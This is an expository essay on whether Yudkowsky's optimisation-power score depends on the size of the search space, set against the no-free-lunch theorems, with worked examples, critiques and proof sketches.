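# Does measured optimisation power depend on the size of the search space? Scoring a search under no-free-lunch assumptions

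## Search problems and the optimisation-power score

Optimisation power measures, in bits, how small a target a process hits within a space of possible outcomes. The process can be a person drawing up a plan, a population evolving under natural selection or a computer program looking for a good design. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the measure in *Optimization* (2008) while explaining what he meant by intelligence, and gave a fuller account the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure has since become a starting point for work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. By 2008, computer scientists had already been studying search algorithms with different tools for more than a decade, and their work supplies the terms for describing a search precisely.

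### The parts of a search problem

Suppose a workshop has eight propeller designs and wants the one with the most thrust. The eight designs are the search space, the set of candidate points an optimiser could try. N is the size of the space, so here N = 8. The objective function gives each point a value, which the optimiser tries to make as good as possible. Here, that value is the design's thrust in a test tank. Mounting an untried design and measuring its thrust is one evaluation, and m is the number of evaluations. The trace is the sequence of values these evaluations produce, which after three tests might be 41, 37 and 52 newtons.

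Most real search spaces are larger than this. A design with thirty yes-or-no choices has about a billion points. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume only that the space and the set of possible values are finite. This holds for any search on a digital computer, because the computer stores each number in 32 or 64 bits.

In a black-box search, the optimiser learns about the objective function only by evaluating it. Doerr and Winzen (2011), in *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, describe an oracle that returns a value for each candidate and reveals nothing more. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, says that such an optimiser cannot inspect the function itself, for example by using its gradient (the direction in which the value changes fastest). A workshop that used the equations of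 fluid flow to calculate thrust from the shape of the blades would not be doing black-box search.

The description also covers cases where the objective function is known in full, because people often search as if they did not know it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. People often run the same algorithm whatever the list, so they make no use of the particular features of the one they have.

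Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, describe a black-box optimiser as a rule that takes the points visited so far and their values, and returns a point not yet visited. The optimiser evaluates that point, adds the result to the record and applies the rule again. Wolpert and Macready judge performance from this record alone, for instance by the best value in it, and their theory does not cover clock time. They count only distinct evaluations, since many practical algorithms do not keep track of the points they have visited and return to some of them. The count includes every new point the algorithm evaluates, even if it does not move there. A hill-climber that examines ten new neighbouring points and moves to the best of them has used ten evaluations in one step.

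Blind search means trying new points without using the values already seen. Spall (2012), in *Stochastic Optimization*, describes the random version, which picks a batch of points at random from the space and keeps the best. Testing the propellers in catalogue order is also blind search. A workshop that noticed its narrow blades doing well and tested a narrower one next would not be searching blindly, although this helps only if thrust varies with width in some regular way.

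### From a ranking to a number of bits

Yudkowsky's score needs a ranking of the outcomes and a way of measuring how many there are. For a finite space, counting will do. Rank all the outcomes, count those at least as good as the one achieved (including that one), and divide by the number of outcomes in the space. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction. If k outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved,

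optimisation power = −log₂(k / N).

In a black-box search the natural outcome to score is the best point visited, so the search space doubles as the space of outcomes. With eight outcomes and no ties, the possible scores are these:

| Outcome achieved | Fraction at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 |
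| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the fraction. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

The score depends only on the order of the outcomes. If the best propeller gave a thousand times the thrust of the second best, the two would still score 3 bits and 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, consider this a defect. They argue that coming second out of three should score higher when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. They tried to include the sizes of the differences in the measure but didn't find a replacement that satisfied them. One attempt failed because anyone could make the score as low as they liked by adding a terrible outcome that had no chance of happening.

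The score uses a logarithm for two reasons. First, a logarithm turns very small fractions into numbers of a manageable size. Yudkowsky remarks that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a play by Shakespeare. Second, scores on independent tasks add. If an optimiser lands in the top quarter on one task (2 bits) and the top eighth on another (3 bits), the pair of results falls in a target that fills 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 of the joint space, so the joint score is 5 bits.

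The addition holds only if "at least as good" means at least as good on every task. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks sequences of three coin flips by their number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, one for each coin. Two heads and a tail would score 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits if each coin were scored separately, but they score only 1 bit on the joint ranking, because four of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. The joint ranking allows heads on one coin to make up for tails on another, so more results count as at least as good.

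### What the score was for

Yudkowsky also interprets the fraction as the probability of an outcome at least this good if no optimiser had been present. The score then expresses how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that nothing was steering towards it. Counting outcomes gives the right probability only if they would all be equally likely without the optimiser. If they would not be, his definition allows a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the optimiser were absent or did nothing special.

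From this reading he concluded that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on the post objected that the inference also depends on how probable the observed outcome would be if an optimiser was at work. Suppose any optimiser under consideration would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, but the score still limits how strong the evidence for an optimiser can be. Learning that an outcome was at least this good can multiply the odds in favour of an optimiser by at most 2 to the power of the score, and by that much only if the optimiser was certain to do so well.

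The ranking must also be chosen independently of the outcome. Otherwise, any string of thirty coin flips could score 30 bits, because we could posit a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky would attribute a goal to a system only if stating the goal shortens the whole description of what happens. Search problems avoid this difficulty because the objective function fixes the ranking before the search begins.

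### One outcome, a whole process, and the effort spent

So far the score applies to a single outcome, but an optimiser that relies partly on luck will do better on some runs than on others. A comment under the same 2008 post shows why this matters, using a puzzle with eight states, of which six are tied for worst, one is better and one is best. A machine that always leaves the puzzle in the best state scores 3 bits. If it does the puzzle twice, its total is 6 bits because scores on independent tasks add, though the machine is no stronger than before.

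Dividing by the number of runs removes that oddity, but the score still depends on luck. Suppose a second machine sometimes reaches the best state, which scores 3 bits, and otherwise reaches the second best, which scores 2. Three runs scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits average 2.33. If the machine reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, its true average is 2.9999, and those three results were very unlikely. The commenter therefore proposed scoring the machine by its expected score, which weights the score of each outcome by the probability that the machine produces it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimisation power of an action in the same way.

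The expected score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In the untied eight-outcome case, an optimiser that reaches the best outcome half the time and the fourth best the other half has an expected score of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits. An optimiser that always reaches the second-best outcome also scores 2 bits. If the values run evenly from 0 to 7, the consistent optimiser has a slightly higher average value, 6 against 5.5. If the value of the best outcome is raised to ten trillion, the inconsistent optimiser has a far higher average value, but both expected scores are still 2 bits.

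An optimiser with no skill has an expected score above zero. If it picks one of the eight outcomes at random, it averages about 1.09 bits, the mean of the last column in the table. Altair was uneasy about a similar result, that a middling state already scores one bit. He would prefer the average state to score zero and the worst state to score below zero, and he expected differences between the scores of two states to be more useful than the scores themselves.

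The formula does not measure the effort behind an outcome, since m does not appear in it. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes an older definition of intelligence from the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum, who speak of rapidly finding an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand. Optimisation power takes into account the size of the space but not the speed of the search. A workshop that tests all eight propellers is certain to score 3 bits, and a commenter on *Optimization* concluded that, in general, if evaluations and time are ignored, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this by treating intelligence as a separate quantity, optimisation power divided by the resources used.

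A task that people ordinarily judge easier can score higher. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. The first is to produce a string in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a string that plays as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Success scores less because far more strings qualify, yet this task takes real work, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the solution at once. It would be the harder of the two for someone submitting random strings to a black-box tester.

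His answer fits the definition. How long a blind search takes depends on the size of the target, but a searcher who knows something about the problem can take far less time. His answer also makes the meaning of the score depend on what the searcher can infer about points it has not tried.

The formula still includes N, and some early readers complained that the score depends on the size of the space more than on anything else. Suppose the workshop's catalogue grows from eight designs to eighty, but the workshop tests the same three propellers and records the same trace. If all the new designs are worse than the best one tested, k is unchanged while N rises tenfold, so the score rises by log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits). If the new designs are good and bad in the same proportions as the old ones, k also rises tenfold and the score does not change. The workshop cannot tell from its three test-tank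 readings which of these has happened.

The second part of the question is whether the answer depends on which objective functions are probable. Wolpert shows that the performance of any search algorithm depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the objective functions it is run on. The no-free-lunch (NFL) theorems concern the case in which those probabilities give no non-repeating optimiser an advantage over any other, including blind search.

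## How the choice of outcome space changes the score

When the workshop's catalogue grew from eight designs to eighty, the effect on the score depended on how good the new designs were. Suppose an optimiser has achieved some outcome in a space of size N, and k outcomes are at least as good. Someone then adds A more outcomes, of which b are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimiser does nothing further, and its score changes by

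log₂((N + A) / N) − log₂((k + b) / k).

The larger space raises the score and the larger target lowers it. The score goes up overall whenever good outcomes are rarer among the additions than in the original space (b/A < k/N).

Suppose the best propeller the workshop tested ranks second among the original eight:

| The 72 new designs | Designs at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None added yet | 2 of 8 | 2 |
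| All worse than the one achieved | 2 of 80 | 5.32 |
| Good and bad in the old proportions | 20 of 80 | 2 |
| All better than the one achieved | 74 of 80 | 0.11 |

If the added outcomes are all worse, multiplying the size of the space by c raises the score by log₂ c bits, whatever the score was before, and this increase has no upper limit. Adding better outcomes can lower the score by no more than its original value, because the score cannot fall below zero. Someone choosing the outcome space can therefore raise a score further than they can lower it.

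### Easy tasks with large scores

Tim Tyler, who criticised the measure in several discussions between 2008 and 2012, asked for the smallest prime number between a million and a billion, and then for the smallest between a million and a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 both times. Anyone testing upwards from a million finds it on the third try, since 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901 and 1,000,002 is even. The upper limit affects the score but not the work. If every whole number in the range counts as an outcome, the answer scores 29.9 bits when the limit is a billion and 39.9 when it is a trillion. If only the primes count, on the grounds that nobody would seriously offer anything else, the scores are 25.6 and 35.1 bits.

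In 2012, Stuart Armstrong took up Tyler's point with a simpler task. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and the agent scores 33.2 bits. If the printer can handle twenty, the agent scores 66.4 bits. Each extra digit adds 3.3 bits, although the agent prints 0 every time.

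An agent that prefers large numbers can lose almost all of its score in the same way. On the ten-digit printer, it prints ten nines and scores 33.2 bits. If it still prints ten nines after someone installs the twenty-digit printer, nearly every possible output is better than its own, and its score falls to less than a billionth of a bit.

Another such case is the philosopher Toby Ord's string of ten million identical bits, which scores 9,999,999 bits. Doubling its length would add ten million bits to the score but would require changing only one number in the program that prints it. In the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Ord also described a string that encodes the solution to a large travelling salesman problem, with only two strings acceptable. If that string were also ten million bits long, it would get the same score as the string of identical bits.

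### Repeated games and relabelled outcomes

A space can also grow because an agent repeats an action. *A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018) describes a game in which an agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its payoff. If the agent picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(3/10) = 1.74 bits.

If the agent plays twice, picks 8 both times and the results are ranked by total payoff, 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to at least 16, which gives a score of 2.74 bits. Over three rounds of picking 8, 84 of the 1,000 possible sequences total at least 24, and the score is 3.57 bits. Over ten rounds, it is 8.47 bits. The score rises with the number of rounds even though the agent does all its thinking before the first one.

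Dividing the total by the number of rounds does not fix this. It worked for the puzzle-solving machine of the previous section because the scores from separate runs added up. Here the score per round falls from 1.74 bits to 1.37, then 1.19, and reaches 0.85 after ten rounds. As with Altair's coin flips, ranking by the total lets a 10 in one round make up for a 6 in another. So the longer an agent plays without changing its choice, the stronger it looks in total and the weaker it looks per round. levin suspected that the definition was at fault, since volumes grow with the number of dimensions, but had no replacement. In reply, someone proposed giving more weight to choices that a simple program can produce, which would keep the score from growing without limit.

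Alex Mennen pointed out, in a comment on the same post, that the score also depends on how one represents the available actions. Merging several very similar actions that give the agent the same payoff would change the score. In the propeller catalogue, the second-best of eight designs scores 2 bits. If the catalogue lists the worst design in nine colours, each as a separate entry, there are sixteen entries and the same choice scores 3 bits. If it lists the best design in nine colours instead, ten of the sixteen entries are at least as good as the chosen design, and the score is 0.68 bits. Splitting every design into the same number of colours doesn't change the score.

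These are the three kinds of enlargement again, but this time there is nothing new in the workshop. A defender of the score could say that a twenty-digit printer really does offer more possibilities than a ten-digit one. That defence is not available for the colours, because only the catalogue has changed. levin accepted the point and had no solid solution. (A default distribution would avoid this particular problem, because the nine colours would share the probability of the original design.)

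The difficulty gets worse when the outcomes form a continuous range, so there are no entries to count. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure in such cases. Suppose the workshop can cut propeller blades to any length up to two metres, and the blades at least as good as its choice are exactly those under one metre. Measured by length, these blades make up half the range, and the choice scores 1 bit. Measured by the area the blades sweep as they turn, they make up a quarter of the range, and the choice scores 2 bits. Both measures are natural, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. For outcomes in the world at large, even the list of possible outcomes is in doubt. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought it tricky to talk coherently about all possible states.

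### Size and difficulty

Tyler drew a stronger conclusion from his examples, arguing under *Measuring Optimization Power* that beyond a certain point, the size of a search space often has no bearing on how hard the search is. He gave the example of compressing the human genome, which means finding a short program that outputs it. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably doesn't make the search harder, since a sensible searcher starts with the short programs. But it adds about 72 billion bits to the score, all for programs the searcher never looks at.

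Others had made similar objections a month earlier, under *Optimization*. Phil Goetz said that finding the point closest to the origin gets no harder as the range or the number of dimensions increases. Shane Legg, who had been working on formal definitions of machine intelligence, argued more generally that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the values slope smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible if the values offer no guidance or lead the searcher away from it.

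How much the size matters depends on what the searcher has to go on. Suppose exactly one number is acceptable, and compare the work needed to find it among all the ten-digit and all the twenty-digit outputs of Armstrong's printer:

| What the searcher has to go on | Tries, ten digits | Tries, twenty digits |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" after each try | about 5 billion on average | about 5 × 10¹⁹ on average |
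| "Too high" or "too low" after each try | at most 34 | at most 67 |
| Knowing the answer beforehand | 1 | 1 |

The score is 33.2 bits for ten digits and 66.4 bits for twenty, regardless of who is searching. It happens to match the number of tries needed by a searcher who can halve the range each time. For a searcher told only "right" or "wrong", the number of tries grows exponentially with the score, and for one who already knows the answer, it does not increase.

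This also limits Yudkowsky's answer to Ord that the string of identical bits would be hard to find by submitting random strings to a black-box tester. A later commenter replied that this depends on what the tester returns. If it grades each attempt, finding the string becomes the easier task again. Suppose the grade is the number of pairs of neighbouring bits that differ. A searcher could move along the string, flipping every bit after each position in turn and keeping the change if the grade improved. Each test settles one pair, so about ten million evaluations would be enough, whereas submitting random strings would take about 2 to the power 9,999,999.

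Yudkowsky did not dispute that large spaces can be easy to search. He replied to Legg that the difficulty of a problem, meaning the mental effort it seems to demand, is different from the optimisation power exerted in solving it, and that both are different from the intelligence used. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which exerted optimisation power in every game, even though its programmers, once they had built it, could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Winning might then seem effortless, but he argued that Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, should be compared with Deep Blue and not with the people who pressed the button.

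Yudkowsky also doubted that a space has any inherent difficulty. He gave the example of a smooth slope, which natural selection would move down in small steps, while a human engineer would look at the first and second derivatives and jump. He asked which of these was the inherent easiness of the space, and said he took simple random selection as his base case. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader, David, argued that an optimiser able to find the highest of many peaks should outscore one that can only climb a single hill. Yudkowsky answered that he was only trying to measure how much of the space was at least as good as the outcome reached, not to describe the space's structure relative to a particular way of searching.

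Distinguishing power from effort adequately answers the complaint that easy tasks get high scores, because a score can measure how small the target is without measuring how hard it was to hit. But the score also depends on N, the size of the outcome space, and there is no agreed N. Armstrong's agent prints the same 0 on both printers, yet its score on one is double its score on the other. If optimisation power is purely the smallness of the target, someone still has to choose what to compare the target with, and the distinction does not help with that choice.

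Even if everyone agreed on N, the score would not measure ability. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion that Armstrong began, a commenter compares two tasks of the same size. The first is to find the number that, added to one given number, gives another, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find a combination of true and false values that makes a given logical formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard search. The commenter noted that the tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each. A pocket calculator would then earn the same score as a machine that could solve any satisfiability problem.

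Whether this counts against the measure depends on what one wants from it. Yudkowsky had introduced it in *Optimization* as a way to quantify the power of a mind. Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score on Goetz's problem, yet nobody would call it a powerful mind. Yudkowsky said he would call something an optimisation process only if it reached the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. This requirement rules out flukes, but a simple downhill method meets it on Goetz's problem because it reaches the origin from anywhere.

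Armstrong and Tyler argued over a related gap in the 2012 discussion. Tyler repeated the objection about exhaustive search. Armstrong replied that the score is based on the outcome a system actually achieves, which already reflects its limits on time and memory. A machine that relies on exhaustive search and faces destruction in a year may achieve nothing, and would then score zero. Tyler agreed that the objection was largely ineffectual, but said that someone still had to specify the limits, because otherwise a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would get different scores and the metric would be ill-defined. Armstrong answered that the metric is well defined if the score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm. This specifies the optimiser but leaves the outcome space open, a point on which Armstrong sided with Tyler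 a few weeks later when he wrote about the printer.

### Comparing optimisers in a shared space

David suggested defining optimisation power relative to a given space, or a given class of spaces, to make comparisons between optimisers with the same target space more meaningful. If both of his climbers faced the same collection of landscapes, the one that can cross valleys would have the higher average score, because the other would get stuck on minor peaks.

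If two optimisers share a space, N drops out of the comparison. Let k₁ be the number of outcomes at least as good as the first optimiser's result, and k₂ the number at least as good as the second's. The first optimiser leads by

log₂(k₂ / N) − log₂(k₁ / N) = log₂(k₂ / k₁).

If one workshop finds the second-best propeller and another finds the fourth-best, the first scores 1 bit higher. Adding seventy-two terrible designs to the search space would raise both scores by 3.32 bits, so the difference would still be 1 bit. Similarly, on Armstrong's printer, an agent that prints 0 scores 1 bit higher than an agent that prints 1, whether the printer has ten digits or twenty.

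A shared space therefore solves the problem of padding with bad outcomes, the enlargement that distorts the score most, but the choice of space can still affect the comparison. Adding eight designs better than both workshops' results would change the counts from 2 and 4 to 10 and 12, and the lead would shrink to 0.26 bits. Adding designs that fall between the two results would widen it. The comparison also works only within one space. levin wanted a score that would make it meaningful to say that AlphaZero was better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess, but N does not cancel when the two spaces differ. David did not think that size was the main issue. He said that making a hill larger leaves the problem essentially the same, and that the structure of the space limits what a given optimiser can do.

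The agent in the printer example knows that smaller numbers are better, so when the twenty-digit printer arrives, it can tell without printing anything that every new output is worse than 0. Someone looking for the first prime above a million can likewise ignore a higher upper limit. The workshop has no such knowledge of the 72 designs added to its catalogue, unless thrust varies with design in some regular way. Legg thought that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny his point that tiny targets can be easy to find.

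## What the no-free-lunch theorems assume and prove

In 1997, Wolpert and Macready proved the theorem Legg had in mind: if every possible objective function counts equally, all optimisers that never revisit a point produce any given trace equally often. In a search for the highest value, a hill-climber and a hill-descender therefore do equally well when averaged over all functions, and neither beats blind search.

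To put this in symbols, suppose the search space has N points and the objective function can take v different values. Each point can have any of the v values, so there are vᴺ possible objective functions. Write P(t | f, m, a) for the probability that optimiser a produces the trace t when it makes m evaluations of the function f. Then for any two optimisers a and b, any m up to N, and any trace t of m values,

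∑ P(t | f, m, a) = ∑ P(t | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over all vᴺ functions. If an optimiser is deterministic, every term is 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of functions on which it produces t.

Suppose the workshop's test tank shows thrust to the nearest ten newtons, as a single digit from 0 to 9. The earlier readings of 41, 37 and 52 newtons would appear as 4, 4 and 5. Eight designs with ten possible readings each allow 10⁸ (100 million) objective functions, and three tests can produce 1,000 different traces. Each trace comes from exactly 100,000 functions, no matter how the workshop chooses its three designs, even if it bases each choice on the readings so far.

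Any measure of performance that depends only on the trace therefore has the same average for every optimiser. Igel adds in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that for deterministic optimisers the variance and all other statistics match too. If one optimiser beats another on some set of functions, it must lose by the same total amount on the remaining functions.

The no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with Legg's point that a smooth slope makes a tiny target easy to find. A hill-climber gains on functions with such a slope, but across all possible functions it loses exactly as much on those where following the slope leads the wrong way.

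The totals have to balance, but individual wins and losses can differ in size. Wolpert and Macready constructed two optimisers for a space of three points and three values, and a performance measure that runs from 0 to 2. One optimiser beats the other by 2 on one function and never loses by more than 1 on any function. A greater number of small losses offsets the large win.

### The assumptions

The theorems require the search space and the set of values to be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that for functions of real numbers, such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

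The optimiser must not repeat points. A workshop that tested the same propeller three times would always record three equal readings, but only 1% of the 1,000 possible traces consist of three equal digits. Evolutionary algorithms can repeat points, as Igel notes, because they often create candidates by making changes that they are equally likely to reverse. A look-up table of visited points prevents repeats but uses extra memory.

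All information about the objective function must come from evaluations. This excludes branch and bound, a method that rejects whole groups of candidates at once. In the travelling salesman problem, if the first half of a route is longer than the best complete route found so far, branch and bound discards every route that begins with that half, without evaluating any of them. This requires access to the lengths of partial routes.

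The theorem measures search effort only by the number of evaluations, not by the work done between them. An optimiser that runs a long simulation before each choice is treated the same as one that goes through the catalogue in order. Igel finds this reasonable for most applications, since evaluating a candidate usually takes much longer than choosing it. The exception is a function that is quick to evaluate but has very many variables. With CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method, the time spent on internal updates grows with the square of the number of variables and can dominate the running time.

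Performance must depend only on the values in the trace, not on which points produced them. The best value found and the number of evaluations needed to pass a threshold both meet this requirement. Optimisation power also meets it, but only when the trace covers the whole space, because k is the number of points in the whole space that are at least as good as the outcome, and the first m values don't determine it. The theorem also holds for m = N, where the optimiser continues until it has visited every point. The first m values of this complete trace give the outcome, and all N values together give k. The count-based score after m evaluations therefore also has the same distribution for every optimiser.

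The no-free-lunch theorem gives every objective function the same weight. It can be read as a count of functions, with no probabilities involved, or as an average under a uniform prior. Only the second reading gives an expectation about the next problem an optimiser will face, and that expectation is only as reliable as the prior.

The theorem also covers randomised optimisers. A randomised optimiser could make all its random draws before the search begins and then follow a deterministic rule. Its results are therefore a weighted average of deterministic optimisers' results, and under the theorem those results are all the same. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version for objective functions that change during the search, provided one averages over all the ways they could change.

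### The proof

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, calls that proof overly complicated and gives a shorter one. For the uniform prior, it goes like this:

1. Each of the vᴺ functions has probability (1/v)ᴺ. Drawing a value for each point separately, with all v values equally likely, would give every function this same probability. So under the uniform prior, the values at different points are independent and identically distributed.
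2. Suppose the optimiser has evaluated m points. There are vᴺ⁻ᵐ functions that agree with everything it has seen, and they are still equally probable. At any given unvisited point, each value occurs in exactly 1/v of these functions.
3. This fraction is the same at every unvisited point and for every trace so far. Whichever new point the optimiser chooses, each value has probability 1/v of coming next.
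4. The same is true of the first value. Any particular trace of m values therefore has probability (1/v)ᵐ for every optimiser, which means that each optimiser produces it on vᴺ⁻ᵐ of the vᴺ functions.

In the workshop, 100,000 functions fit the readings 4, 4 and 5. Each of the five untested designs has a reading of 9 in 10,000 of those functions. Even if the best design so far has narrow blades, an untested design with narrower blades has the same 1 in 10 chance of reading 9 as any other untested design.

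Repeated points would break the third step, since the optimiser already knows what value it will get when it returns to a point.

### Sixteen functions on four points

Igel and Toussaint illustrate the theorem with a case small enough to check easily by hand. There are four points, A, B, C and D, and each has the value 0 or 1, where 1 is better. This gives 2⁴ = 16 functions.

A fixed-order optimiser visits A, B, C and D in that order, whatever values it finds. An adaptive optimiser also starts at A, but its next move depends on the value at its current point. If the value is 1, it goes to the first unvisited point in alphabetical order, and if the value is 0, it goes to the last.

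| Values at A, B, C, D (also the fixed-order trace) | Order of the adaptive optimiser's visits | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | A, D, C, B | 0000 |
| 0001 | A, D, B, C | 0100 |
| 0010 | A, D, C, B | 0010 |
| 0011 | A, D, B, C | 0101 |
| 0100 | A, D, C, B | 0001 |
| 0101 | A, D, B, C | 0110 |
| 0110 | A, D, C, B | 0011 |
| 0111 | A, D, B, C | 0111 |
| 1000 | A, B, D, C | 1000 |
| 1001 | A, B, D, C | 1010 |
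| 1010 | A, B, D, C | 1001 |
| 1011 | A, B, D, C | 1011 |
| 1100 | A, B, C, D | 1100 |
| 1101 | A, B, C, D | 1101 |
| 1110 | A, B, C, D | 1110 |
| 1111 | A, B, C, D | 1111 |

The first and last columns contain the same sixteen traces in a different order. If both optimisers stop after two evaluations, each produces the traces 00, 01, 10 and 11 on four functions per trace, so each finds a 1 on twelve of the sixteen functions, though not the same twelve. The adaptive optimiser succeeds on 0001 and 0011, where the fixed-order one fails, and the reverse happens on 0100 and 0110.

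Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, prove that for any non-repeating deterministic optimiser on a finite space, each complete trace comes from exactly one function. The function can be reconstructed from the trace and the optimiser's rule. The rule gives the first point, the rule and the first value give the second point, and so on until every value is matched to a point. Two different functions therefore cannot produce the same complete trace. Since there are as many complete traces as functions, each trace must occur exactly once.

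Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran all 24 fixed orders on these sixteen functions and counted the evaluations each needed to reach the minimum. The results agreed with the theorem, but fixed orders are a small part of what it covers. A deterministic optimiser can start at any of four points, then choose among three points after each of the two possible values, and between two points after each of the four possible pairs of values. That makes 4 × 3² × 2⁴ = 576 optimisers, and all but the 24 fixed orders use the values they see to choose later points.

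### Restricted sets of functions

People who use optimisers usually care about only some functions. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out which sets of functions give every non-repeating optimiser the same distribution of traces. If the functions in a set are equally probable, this happens if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set.

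The four functions with a single 1 (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) form a closed set. On these, the fixed-order optimiser finds the 1 after 1, 2, 3 and 4 evaluations, and the adaptive optimiser after 1, 4, 3 and 2. Both average 2.5 evaluations. Without 0100, the set is no longer closed, and the averages are 2.67 for the fixed-order optimiser and 2 for the adaptive one.

The proof by Rowe and colleagues uses the fact that each optimiser produces each complete trace on exactly one function. Suppose the set is closed and optimiser a produces some complete trace on a function f in the set. Optimiser b produces the same trace on some function g. The functions f and g have the same values, possibly at different points, so g is a shuffle of f and must also be in the set. Hence b produces every trace on the set that a does, and the same argument holds with a and b swapped.

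Now suppose the set contains f but not its shuffle g. Optimiser a cannot produce the trace it would produce on g, because it produces that trace on no other function. But another optimiser produces this trace on f, so the two optimisers produce different sets of traces. In the example, the fixed-order optimiser cannot produce the trace 0100 once the function 0100 is missing, whereas the adaptive optimiser produces it on 0001.

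Sroka also built two other collections of test functions by adding and subtracting the original ones. On these, the ranking of the fixed orders changed, and some orders did consistently better than others. If all functions in a collection are weighted equally, the theorem allows such differences in average performance only if the collection is not closed under permutation.

A closed set can include a lot of information. Suppose the workshop finds an old list of the eight designs' thrusts, all different, but without the names of the designs. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match thrusts to designs, and together they form a closed set. The values are no longer independent, since once a design has produced 52 newtons, no other design can. The workshop can also tell when it has found the best design and stop testing. But the list doesn't show which design is best, so no order of testing is better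 than another.

Toussaint equates closure under permutation with independent values, which is too strict, as this example shows. Igel and Toussaint had noted in an earlier paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that independent and identically distributed values are sufficient but not necessary for no free lunch.

### Unequal probabilities

The exact condition for functions with different probabilities uses histograms. A function's histogram records how many points have each value, so 0100 and 0001, which each have three 0s and one 1, have the same histogram. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that two functions have the same histogram exactly when one is a shuffle of the other. Shuffling moves values between points without changing how many points have each value. Conversely, if two functions have the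 same histogram, pairing each point of one with a point of the other that has the same value gives the shuffle.

So a set is closed under permutation if, whenever it contains a function, it also contains every other function with the same histogram. The sixteen functions fall into five groups by histogram, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members.

Igel and Toussaint (2004) prove that no free lunch holds exactly when any two functions with the same histogram are equally probable. Functions with different histograms can have different probabilities. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such distributions block uniform.

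For example, suppose each of the four points independently has a 10% chance of being a 1. Each function with a single 1 then has probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, and each function with two 1s has probability 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081. This prior is far from uniform, but functions with the same number of 1s are equally probable, so all optimisers still perform the same.

The functions with a given histogram form a closed set, and if they are equally probable, all optimisers have the same distribution of traces on that set. The optimisers' distributions still match when the sets are combined with any weights, so the condition is sufficient.

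To show that this condition is also necessary, Igel and Toussaint take two functions, f and g, with the same histogram but different probabilities. Optimiser a visits the points in a fixed order. Optimiser b visits them in another fixed order, chosen so that its complete trace on g is the same as a's on f. The performance measure is 1 for this trace and 0 for any other. Each optimiser produces the trace on only one function, so the expected performance of a is the probability of f, and that of b is the probability of g. These probabilities differ, so the optimisers' expected performances differ too.

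If 0100 has probability 0.4 and each of the other three functions with a single 1 has probability 0.2, an optimiser that visits A, B, C, D produces the trace 0100 with probability 0.4. One that visits A, D, C, B produces it only on 0001, which has probability 0.2. The first optimiser also finds the 1 sooner, after 2.4 evaluations on average rather than 2.8. Starting at B reduces the average to 2.2. Although all of these optimisers search blindly, prior knowledge about where the good points are is enough to make one better than another.

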